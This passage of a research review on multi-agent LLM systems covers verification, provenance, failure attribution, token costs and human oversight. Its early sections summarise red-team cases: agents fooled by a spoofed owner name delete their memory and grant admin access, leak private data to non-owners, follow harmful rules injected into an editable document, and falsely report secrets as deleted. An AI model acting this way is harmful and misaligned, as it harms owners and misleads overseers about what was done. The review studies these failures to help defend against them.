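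The paper presents eleven main cases and five in which the failure the researchers expected did not occur. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so the cases show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

In one case, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the researcher's account number had not changed and refused to obey. In a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, it accepted the name without using the account number, which was also available there. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions,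 although this works only on platforms that have such numbers.

In another case, two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents correctly rejected the claim, but they verified the owner's identity by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. A thief in control of that account would also have claimed to be the owner. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other form of proof the sender offered, so an owner who had really lost the account could not have proved their identity. A sound check would have used a separate channel or a trusted third person, but the agents often had access to neither.

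### Permission to give an instruction

An agent that knows who sent a message must still check what that person is allowed to request. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* mostly considered whether a request looked harmful, and carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.

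Permissions in the email software could have prevented both disclosures. If the software releases the owner's mail only in sessions that the owner has opened, the wording of a request no longer matters. Leaving the decision to the model also gives inconsistent results. When a researcher asked two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The agent that refused later warned the other, and the two agreed to be more cautious, so communication between agents can spread good practice as well as errors.

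Shapira and colleagues argue that better models alone won't solve this problem, because a model receives instructions and data as tokens in the same context and cannot reliably separate them. A document that an agent opens for information can therefore change the agent's behavior. In one case, an agent adopted rules stored in a document that someone other than its owner could still edit. After that person added harmful rules, the agent followed them, and it also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Because a document can change after it is checked, its identity record should include a checksum of the approved version.

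The US standards institute NIST listed agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities when it announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether current agents can support such standards.

### Reports of work that did not happen

In the same study, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually proposed resetting its email account, and the researcher agreed. The agent then reported that the secret was gone. But the reset had removed only the email set-up on the agent's machine, and the agent's owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The agent had also lost access to its mail, which the owner had to restore by hand.

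Checking the agent's machine would have seemed to confirm the false report, because the email had disappeared from there. The end-to-end principle again applies, so the check has to examine the state the requester cares about, which here is the mailbox on the provider's server.

A statement about information can also be true of one copy and false of another. When a researcher complained that an agent had published her name, the agent removed names from its stored memory and told her that the record was gone. A second researcher discovered that the names were still in the context of the current conversation. A completion report is therefore easier to test when the agent states what it changed and where, such as "I removed six names from the memory file", than when it writes only "deleted".

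Ideally, software should do this inspection. A program can request the web page and compare the figures, or search the mailbox for the deleted message. An orchestrator that instead asks the agent whether it is sure gets a second report from the same source.

### A record that travels with the claim

Inspection settles whether an action happened, but a claim such as "Delays fell by 8%" has to be compared with its source, and a receiver several handoffs away may not know what the source was. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, address this by attaching a provenance record to each claim. In the bus example, the record could look like this:

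| Field | Researcher to analyst | Analyst to writer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Delays fell by 8% on the eleven monitored routes | On the eleven monitored routes, delays fell by 8% |
| Support status | Supported | Supported |
| Source | Bus operator's records | Bus operator's records |
| Evidence | Delay table and its footnote | Delay table and its footnote |
| Transmission history | Researcher | Researcher, analyst |

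The analyst receives the whole record, writes its own version of the claim and returns the record in a structured format. It copies the status, source and evidence unchanged, and the history gains one entry. The writer does the same. Because the claim has a separate field, an agent can reword it without changing the information about what supports it.

Cao and Dou tested this with claims from FEVER, a collection of statements for checking against Wikipedia. They chose only claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents, each a separate model call told to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. In the baseline, agents passed on only text. No agent received new evidence in either version, so the claim's support status should not have changed.

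The researchers used five small open models. Each model first filled all five positions in its own chain, and then the five formed one mixed chain in a fixed order. A separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compared each output with the original claim. The two counted as equivalent if each followed from the other.

In the chains that used a single model throughout, the share of equivalent outputs fell from 74.73% after the first agent to 62.67% after the fifth when agents passed on only text. With provenance records, it fell from 98.07% to 96.95%. The results after the fifth agent were:

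| Result | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed, text only | Mixed, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Original kept, details added | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Unsupported share of the text | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

For the last row, the researchers split each output into small factual statements and counted those that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported.

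The improvement is large, but it may not come entirely from the provenance information. In the single-model chains, about 23 points of the final 34-point gap already existed after the first agent. The baseline agents had to write a free-form summary and call it verified, which may have encouraged them to correct or expand the claim. The other agents filled in a form with a field for the claim, and might have copied it more faithfully even if the form had no fields for source or evidence. Cao and Dou leave testing the components separately to future work.

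Copying a claim accurately also adds no support for it. The framework neither verifies nor blocks claims, so it helps only if a later agent or a person notices the "unsupported" status and acts on it. The experiment did not test whether they would.

The models also damaged some of the records. In the single-model chains, between 84.32% and 93.57% of outputs at each stage preserved every field. Each output was compared only with the record that the agent received, so an agent that perfectly copied a damaged record still passed. The five percentages imply that between 52% and 84% of the chains kept the record intact at every stage. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B preserved the claim's meaning in 95.80% of cases but the complete record in only 64.60%. Software can avoid these losses by copying the fields and having the model write only the claim.

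### Recording why an agent changed its position

A provenance record describes a claim but not what the receiver did with it. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose recording that too. They use "belief" to mean a statement that an agent stores and that guides its later actions, and they do not claim that models believe things as people do.

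Suppose the analyst has been working with a fall of 5% and changes the figure to 8%. The record would contain the old and new figures, the evidence for the change and the reliability of its source. Before the change takes effect, a component the proposal calls a "Cognitive Firewall" would compare the strength of the evidence with signs of manipulation, such as an appeal to the receiver's self-image. It could limit or reject a change backed by strong pressure but little evidence. Other rules would determine whether the new figure could be stored in long-term memory or sent to other agents.

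The proposal is particularly relevant when agents agree. If the writer and the reviewer both repeat the researcher's 8%, software could use a log of updates to trace the figure back to the researcher and count it once. Li and colleagues give the example of a seller who controls a group of agents that bid in an online auction. A buyer may mistake the bids for independent interest and conclude that the item is valuable.

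This is a design proposal, so it isn't evidence that such a system works. Li and colleagues list false alarms, scale and misuse among the difficulties. Another difficulty is that the log is useful only if its entries are accurate. Software can reliably record which messages and documents entered the context before a change, but if the model writes its own reason for the change, that reason is another claim that needs checking.

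### What a model judge can check

Comparing claims with sources by hand is slow, so developers often give the job to a model judge. A judge that sees only the conversation can find errors that are visible there, such as contradictions, faulty arithmetic or unanswered questions. Pitre and colleagues tested models on errors of this kind by comparing their labels for failed debates with labels that human annotators had agreed on. The models scored 0.91 for broad types of error and 0.84 for specific ones, where 1 means that they found every error the annotators found and no others.

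A judge often can't tell that a figure is wrong without seeing its source, which is why Singh and Pawar's judge missed many of the planted errors when it didn't have the company filings. A judge with the relevant page in its context can compare the claim against it. If the claim is an exact number, a simple program can make the same comparison with less computation.

Knowing the correct final answer can also help a judge find the step that caused a run to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o. On logs from automatically generated teams, a judge that read one step at a time found the step in 25.5% of cases when it knew the answer and 15.3% when it did not. The paper reports that the answer helped in every comparison, but its results include exceptions. On logs from a team that people had designed, the same method scored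 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it, a difference of about one log. Length was a bigger problem for these logs, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on those with more than 90 steps.

A judge may also share the writer's blind spots. If a model misremembers a fact, a second call to the same model may well accept the mistake as correct. Pitre and colleagues found that teams of copies of one model failed to correct errors more often than mixed teams, though they had fewer communication failures. They suggest that the copies coordinate easily but leave the same assumptions unchallenged. This is weak evidence about judges, because the comparison concerns debates and the mixed teams differed in other ways too. But it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a judge gives inflated grades to wrong answers it would have given itself.

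Using a judge from another company reduces this risk, although different models tend to make the same mistakes. Giving the judge the source probably helps more, because the source can contradict an error that both models learned in training. The judge may still misread the source, so the judge's approval should be recorded as one model's reading of a named document, not as proof.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

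When every check misses an error, the developer has to work out where it began. Zhang and colleagues made this task, called failure attribution, measurable by publishing the Who&When benchmark. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step.

They define a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The original run is τ, and τ(i,t) is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. The mistake is decisive if

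Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Suppose the researcher fails to mention at step 3 that the 8% figure covers only eleven routes, and the analyst applies it to the whole city at step 6. Correcting either step would have made the report correct, so the benchmark attributes the failure to the researcher at step 3.

The experts needed between 23 and 31 hours each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. GPT-4o did much worse. It was best at finding the agent when it read the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at finding the step when it read one step at a time, and was right 14.2% of the time. For the automatically generated teams, which took at most ten steps, random guessing would have found the step 19% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did when it read one step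 at a time without being given the task's correct answer.

Errors in individual cases matter less if a developer wants to know which agent to improve. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, and all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the human-designed team's logs, taken together.

### Better tracing in 2026

Newer methods first reconstruct which steps used information from which others. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to connect each step with the earlier results and instructions it relied on. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

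In one log, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but missed *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the team answered that five films appeared in both, but the correct number was six. Because the table from step 12 contained *Demon Slayer*, DeFA placed the error at step 16.

Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods on Who&When and on 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. DeFA was the most accurate at finding the exact step with all three models they tried. The table shows its best results, which it achieved with the model GLM-5.2.

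| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Pro, agent | Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods in Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% | – | – |
| Whole log at once, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The newer model by itself identified the agent at fault more often than GPT-4o had, but most of the improvement in finding the exact step came from the method. The high scores on Who&When Pro are weaker evidence about ordinary failures because that benchmark uses planted errors. Even the simple method found the step in 69.7% of its logs, compared with 17.9% in the original benchmark, where the failures arose naturally.

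DeFA helps much less when a developer needs only the approximate location of the error. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once came within three steps of the labelled error in 72.8% of Who&When cases, compared with 69.0% for DeFA. In a ten-step run, though, a range of three steps on either side covers most of the log.

Knowing where information came from also doesn't show whether the receiver used it properly. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) describe a program that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the output as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Their method therefore checks, at selected handoffs, whether the receiver used its source faithfully, misread it, accepted it without verification, passed on an existing error or repaired one. A final step reviews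 the whole log alongside these findings and may overrule them.

BLADE had no access to the correct answers. Across five sets with 1,228 failed runs, it found the decisive step in 31.0% to 80.9% of cases, depending on the set. The lowest figure came from natural failures of the human-designed team, and the highest from planted errors. Tracing dependencies alone improved accuracy on three of the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested it and slightly lowered it on the fourth. Examining how the receiver used its source added another 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four. These gains are small. On the set with the lowest accuracy, 3.4 points is two of the 58 logs. In one set with planted errors, however, the examination flagged a possible new error in 70% of the examined handoffs that led into the decisive step, and in only 4% of those that led into earlier steps.

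On the original Who&When logs, BLADE identifies the correct step about 47% of the time and the correct agent about 64% of the time, below DeFA's best results. The two studies used different models and neither tested the other's method, so these results do not show which method is better.

All these scores are also based on a single correct explanation for each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which experts can give several attributions for the same failure, each with its reasons. In the bus example, the researcher should have mentioned the eleven routes, but the analyst should also have asked what the 8% covered. A method that names the analyst gets no credit on Who&When, although fixing the analyst might prevent more failures.

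An attribution is most useful if it leads to a repair. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into instructions for later ones. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. DeFA can therefore help improve a system even though it names the wrong step in nearly half of natural failures. It is not reliable enough to assign blame for a particular failure unless someone also reads the log.

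## What communication between agents costs

A model has to read each message, provenance record and log that agents produce, and providers charge for the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. In a discussion among several agents, reading usually takes far more tokens than writing.

### Why agents read more than they write

Suppose five agents discuss the bus figures for three rounds, and each writes 300 tokens a round. A model keeps no memory between calls, so after every round the software gives each agent the whole discussion again. Each agent reads four messages from the others after the first round (1,200 tokens), eight after the second (2,400 tokens) and twelve after the third (3,600 tokens). In total, each agent reads 7,200 tokens and the team reads 36,000, although it wrote only 4,500.

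For n agents that write m tokens each in every one of r rounds, an agent reads (n − 1) × m × k tokens after round k. Adding up the rounds gives

tokens written = n × m × r

tokens read = n(n − 1) × m × r(r + 1)/2

Doubling the team to ten agents raises the number of tokens read from 36,000 to 162,000, while doubling the rounds to six instead raises it to 126,000. The formula leaves out instructions and tool results. It also leaves out each agent's own earlier messages, which would add 9,000 tokens here. Providers often charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, but even at five times the price, the writing in this example costs less than the reading.

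The total falls if fewer agents read each message. In a hub with one orchestrator and four workers, the orchestrator reads every message and each worker reads only the orchestrator's. Alternatively, a sixth model call can condense each round into a 300-token summary that replaces the discussion so far.

| Arrangement | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 4,500 | 36,000 |
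| Hub | 4,500 | 14,400 |
| Shared summary | 5,400 | 9,600 |

In a hub, the amount of text that agents read grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of roughly with its square. With a shared summary, it also grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Both methods reduce accuracy because a model rewrites the findings before the other agents see them.

### What prompt caching saves

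Much of what agents read is text they have already read. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing a text and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this can cut the price of the repeated tokens to about a tenth.

In the example, half of the 36,000 tokens are messages that the agent read in an earlier round. If those repeated tokens are billed at a tenth of the usual price, the reading costs as much as 19,800 ordinary tokens, a saving of 45%. Over ten rounds the saving would be 74%, because a larger share of the reading is repetition.

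*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) found that caching saved 41% to 80% across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent worked alone on research questions, with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Caching only the instructions saved about as much as caching the whole context, so the savings came mostly from the long instructions, and the result is weak evidence about savings on messages between agents.

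The match has to start at the first token. If the software puts the current time at the top of the instructions, the provider has to process everything after it again, so text that changes is better placed at the end. For the same reason, five agents with different instructions at the top can't share a cache. If they run on the same model, the developer could put the shared discussion first and each agent's role last. Caching also requires a minimum length, typically 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and the stored results expire after five minutes to 24 hours. If an agent waits a day for a person's answer, the developer will probably pay the full price again.

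### Teams compared with one agent

The formula gives the cost of communication but not its value. The post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Google and elsewhere that compared single agents with four kinds of team. The post covers 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the current version of the study's paper covers 260 on six.

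In the independent design, agents work in parallel without exchanging messages, and the software joins their outputs. The centralised design is a hub, and in the decentralised one the agents debate as peers. The hybrid adds some peer messages to a hub. Averaged over all the benchmarks, only the decentralised teams did better than a single agent, and only slightly:

| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification |
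|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The paper describes the overhead as extra tokens in some places and as messages exchanged in others, but the percentages exactly match the increase in turns. For example, 44.3 turns is 515% more than 7.2.

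The researchers state that they gave all designs the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but this can't include all the tokens the teams used. Centralised and decentralised teams had nearly the same success rates as one agent but only about a third as much success per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The paper's appendix also allows a single agent ten steps, while three debating agents each get three rounds of three steps, or 27 steps in total. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from doing more work.

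The averages hide very large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | One agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | About 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | About 21%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | About 56%, independent |
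| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Financial questions divide well because one agent can read the company's filings while another follows the news, and neither needs the other's result to start. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory.

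The small differences mean little because the researchers used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on a single result.

They also conclude that adding agents brings diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45% of cases, and call this their most robust finding. The evidence is weaker than that, because the term that measures diminishing returns was no longer significant in the strictest statistical test (p = 0.105). The single agent's score still predicted the team's score in that test, but this shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

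Kim and Liu report that a formula fitted to the results picks the best design for 87% of new task configurations. For three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, the formula wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid design would be best.

### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and Liu define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The paper's current version keeps both figures but labels them a trace-level measure, which they derived by analysing the text of the run records. A separate task-level measure compares how often teams and single agents fail.

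The figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the time. Independent teams failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times as often, and centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as a single agent. The paper also reports that independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, and that the three designs with communication made 22.7% fewer on average. The figure of 4.4 is therefore not the number of extra errors that a hub lets through.

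Error amplification also did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for the other measurements. The poor results of the independent design are not evidence against voting, because its software joined the agents' answers without comparing them, while a majority vote discards the answers that most agents reject.

### Fewer and shorter messages

Developers can reduce token use by removing links between agents, or whole agents. In the example with five agents, removing one reduces the reading by 40%. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested several levels of pruning on six benchmarks. The target at the best level was to remove a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents. Token use fell by 25.1%, and average accuracy rose from 89.63% to 90.71%. The researchers chose this level because it did best,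 so part of the small gain may be luck. Removing 40% of the agents cut token use by 42.6%, but accuracy fell to 88.71%, mainly because programming results dropped by 6.5 points. Some of the removed agents had apparently been contributing code or checking it.

*SafeSieve* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) initially uses a language model to judge which links between agents are useful, then relies increasingly on how the team performs. This reduced token use by 12.4% to 27.8%, with an average accuracy of 94.01%.

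Pruning does not shorten the remaining messages, as *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) points out. A stricter format can shorten them. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) proposes that agents share only their actions, the state of the task and results that others can reuse, and leave out their deliberation. It reports comparable results with significantly fewer tokens. Doubts are often part of the deliberation and could be lost with it, so the format needs a field for the limits on a result.

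How much a compact format shortens a message depends on the material. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, hexadecimal let a whole manual fit into one short message. Prose can't shrink nearly as much, but *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that restructuring messages, without any training, consistently improved both accuracy and token use.

Asking first also keeps messages short, as it did in the same task, but it requires extra model calls. Sometimes it is better to send no message. In a study with eight receivers, Xie and colleagues built a selector that weighs a message's expected benefit against its cost and the burden on the receiver. Messages helped most when the receiver's own view lacked useful context.

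### Passing internal states instead of text

As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer. It stores them in a key-value cache and uses them to generate the next token. When agents exchange text, the sender generates the message one token at a time, and the receiver computes new keys and values from it. If the sender passes on its cache instead, the receiver can continue as though it had processed the sender's context itself.

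*Beyond tokens* (2026) lists two other kinds of content that agents can exchange without text: embeddings, the numbers that represent tokens as they enter a model, and hidden states, the intermediate results inside it. Caches are the most direct substitute for a shared context, but a cache normally works only with the model that made it, so *Agent Primitives* (2026) uses the same model for all agents.

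In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small adapter that translates one model's cache for another and sends a summary of what the receiver doesn't have. In early experiments, this was 8.5 times faster than communicating by text. The adapter takes up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 megabytes for an earlier adapter, which it sometimes beat on accuracy.

Sending a model's key-value cache instead of text saves computation and waiting time, but the cache is much larger than the text. In a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, a 300-token message takes up about 39 megabytes instead of one or two kilobytes. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) therefore sends the cache of a single layer.

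When agents pass a cache instead of text, people can't read what one agent told another. If the analyst applies the 8% to the whole city, nobody can check whether the researcher's message mentioned the eleven routes. A program can't compare the message's figures with the operator's records, and a model judge has no sentence to grade. Methods that trace a failure to one step also rely on written logs. Agents could write a readable version alongside the cache, but somebody would have to show that the two agree.

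A full cache may also contain more than the sender meant to share. A law firm's agent can leave a privileged document out of a written message, but the cache of its whole context includes the document in a form the firm can't easily inspect. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to detect whether anyone has altered a cache in transit. Like a signature, the watermark wouldn't show whether the contents are true.

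### Exchanges that do not end

The cost formula assumes that the agents stop after r rounds. In *Agents of Chaos*, one exchange between agents went on for nine days.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. Their program reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects (0.7%). The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only loops that are visible in the code and would miss, for example, two agents that keep thanking each other.

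In one confirmed case, the software kept calling the model as long as it output web search requests. Each pass added the request and the reply to the history, then sent the longer history back to the model. The total number of tokens read grows in the same way as in the discussion among five agents. If each pass adds 300 tokens, the model reads about 1.5 million tokens over a hundred passes.

Most frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave the limit out, set it badly or place it where it doesn't cover the loop. Suppose a writer agent may take ten turns before it must hand the draft to a reviewer agent, which hands it back. If the count restarts at each handoff, the two can continue forever without either exceeding its limit. The limit has to apply to the whole exchange, and a token budget has to include what the agents read.

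*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends five separate reasons to stop:

- a check confirms that the goal has been reached
- the loop reaches a fixed number of steps, typically 20 to 50
- it uses up its budget of tokens, time or money
- the last few steps have changed nothing
- an error makes it impossible to continue, such as missing credentials

Stopping because the budget ran out does not count as success. If the software then returns the latest draft without marking it as unfinished, the failure is silent, and the next agent may treat the draft as complete.

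Detecting a lack of progress is the hardest of these. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) measures how much the answer changes between rounds, and adds a final limit that applies regardless of the other signals. But an answer can stop changing because the agents have agreed too early. The number of steps is also a weak signal by itself. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) cites planning tasks in which failed runs needed an average of 9.4 decisions about which agent should act next, and successful runs needed 7.3. Because these averages are so close, a strict cut-off would probably also stop many runs that were about to succeed.

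An agent must also be able to end its run normally. *SHarP* (2026) describes an attempt to save tokens by removing tools from an agent. Without the tool for submitting its answer, the agent could still write the answer but couldn't end the run that way, and the cost went up.

### When one agent is the better choice

If a single agent can hold all the material, dividing the work adds no information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) shows this with a standard result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it. Then

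I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the context they came from, so an ideal reader of the whole context does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

Real models fall short of the ideal, so a good summary may help a model that loses track of a long context. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4 preserved short documents better than long ones. The inequality also doesn't apply if another agent brings in evidence that wasn't in C, such as a document that only that agent is allowed to open.

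Tests on business software gave a similar result. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent that worked through a command line with a pair of agents, one to plan and one to carry out the plan. With the stronger model, the single agent succeeded in 78.7% of tasks at $1.22 per task, while the pair succeeded in 78.8% and cost more. Splitting the work helped weaker models modestly, perhaps because exploring before acting turned up information they would otherwise have missed.

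Comparisons of token use between single-agent and multi-agent runs need to use the same tasks for both. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs because the single agents had the most demanding kind of task.

A single agent is usually better when each step depends on the previous one, when all the material fits into one context, or when it already succeeds often enough. A team is more promising when the work splits into parts that agents can do in parallel, or when different agents hold information they aren't allowed to share in full. A developer who only wants protection against random mistakes can run the same agent several times and take a vote. This multiplies the cost by the number of runs, but the agents don't have to read one another's messages.

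## What people add to exchanges between agents

Many developers have a person read, answer, approve or correct messages while the agents are working. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. It takes the person's time, which token counts don't include, and it is worthwhile only if the person contributes something the agents lack.

### What the planner can contribute

Suppose the four agents are still writing the report on bus delays and the planner is available. She may know something that no agent has in its context, such as a promise to a school that its early bus will stay. She can settle what an instruction means, for instance whether "recent delays" means delays since the new timetable or since January. She can check a claim by phoning the operator to ask whether the winter figures are final. If an agent is about to send a new timetable to 40,000 passengers, she can stop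 it. If a councillor complains about the report, she can take responsibility for it.

An agent with the right tools could do some of this, such as emailing the operator. But it can't learn the planner's unwritten preferences without asking her, and it shouldn't be able to give itself permission.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing law does not treat agents as formally accountable, whereas an operator or supervisor can often be the responsible party. This makes it clearer who has to explain a mistake, but a report that a supervisor signs without looking at the evidence is as likely to be wrong as it would be without the signature.

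### Gains with a simulated person

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) divides a person's part in the work into three channels: clarification, which fills gaps in the information an agent starts with; feedback, which corrects its drafts and intermediate results; and control, which lets the person approve, block or take over an action. The benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service (retail, telecoms and airlines), programming, research and bargaining. Five models tried the tasks alone and then as equal partners of a simulated person, played by GPT-4.1.

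GPT-4.1 also served as one of the agents, and it gained the most. It solved 90 tasks alone and 141 with the simulated partner, going by the published percentages. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 16.9 percentage points, but their average gives each area equal weight, so research, where success rose from 13% to 67%, counts as much as any other area despite having only 30 tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is 12.8 points.

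The reported gain averages 8.4 points across all five models. Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing, even though the simulated person took 41% of the steps in its programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 failed all 30 research tasks both with and without a partner. In most of them, it submitted a proposal after very little consultation.

Some of the gain comes from the design of the tasks, because the researchers gave the simulated person facts that they hid from the agents. An agent working alone can only guess at those facts. The results therefore show that some agents can obtain and use what a person knows, but not that people reason better than agents.

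The researchers also tested the channels separately. For tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed alone, the table shows how many it solved when the simulated person could use one channel or all three. The last row instead shows the share of tasks in which the agent took no protected action without approval.

| What the task required | Clarification | Feedback | Control | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only the person had | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
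| Meeting a hidden requirement | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Reconciling several people's wishes | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Adapting to a changed goal | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| Permission for a protected action | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

Clarification worked best when the agent lacked a fact or a requirement, and feedback worked best when there was a draft to correct. This is plausible, but some of the differences are tiny. The percentages for changed goals are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, and in the last row, 100% and 97% differ by one task out of 35. Control alone also rescued a third of the tasks that lacked information. A refusal can show an agent that something is wrong, but some of these tasks might have succeeded on any second attempt.

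The 100% score for control doesn't require good judgement from the person. The measure counts protected actions taken without approval, so a person who approved everything would also score 100%.

More initiative from the person raised the average success rate but led to some new failures. In one test, the simulated person volunteered relevant information at a fixed point in the work. Compared with the equal partnership, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 52% to 63% in programming and from 67% to 70% in research. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed before, but failed 13 that it had solved. The researchers attributed the new failures to information that came too early, repeated what the agent already had, or distracted it. Each task was run only once, so a few of these changes in either direction may be due to chance.

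Success also depended on how the simulated person behaved. Wu and colleagues tested three personas, and success in bargaining differed by 63 points between the best and the worst. The difference was 33 points in research and 22 in programming, but less than 7 in the three service areas.

A year before HAS-Bench, Zou and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind it, warned that simulated users often fail to reflect the variety of real human input. Simulated users also don't get tired, so the benchmark can't measure how the quality of approvals changes late in a working day.

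### Taking over, or waiting for a question

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tested two ways for agents to work with real experts. In the first, an expert watched the agent and could take over at any time, correct the work and hand it back. In the second, the expert acted only when the agent used a tool to request help. The comparison covers two models and one program, the code editor VSCode.

| Model and task | Alone | Agent can ask | Expert can take over | Expert's time per task in takeover |
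|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic operation | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 16.0 s |
| GPT-5, complete task | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 47.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic operation | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 20.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, complete task | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 62.4 s |

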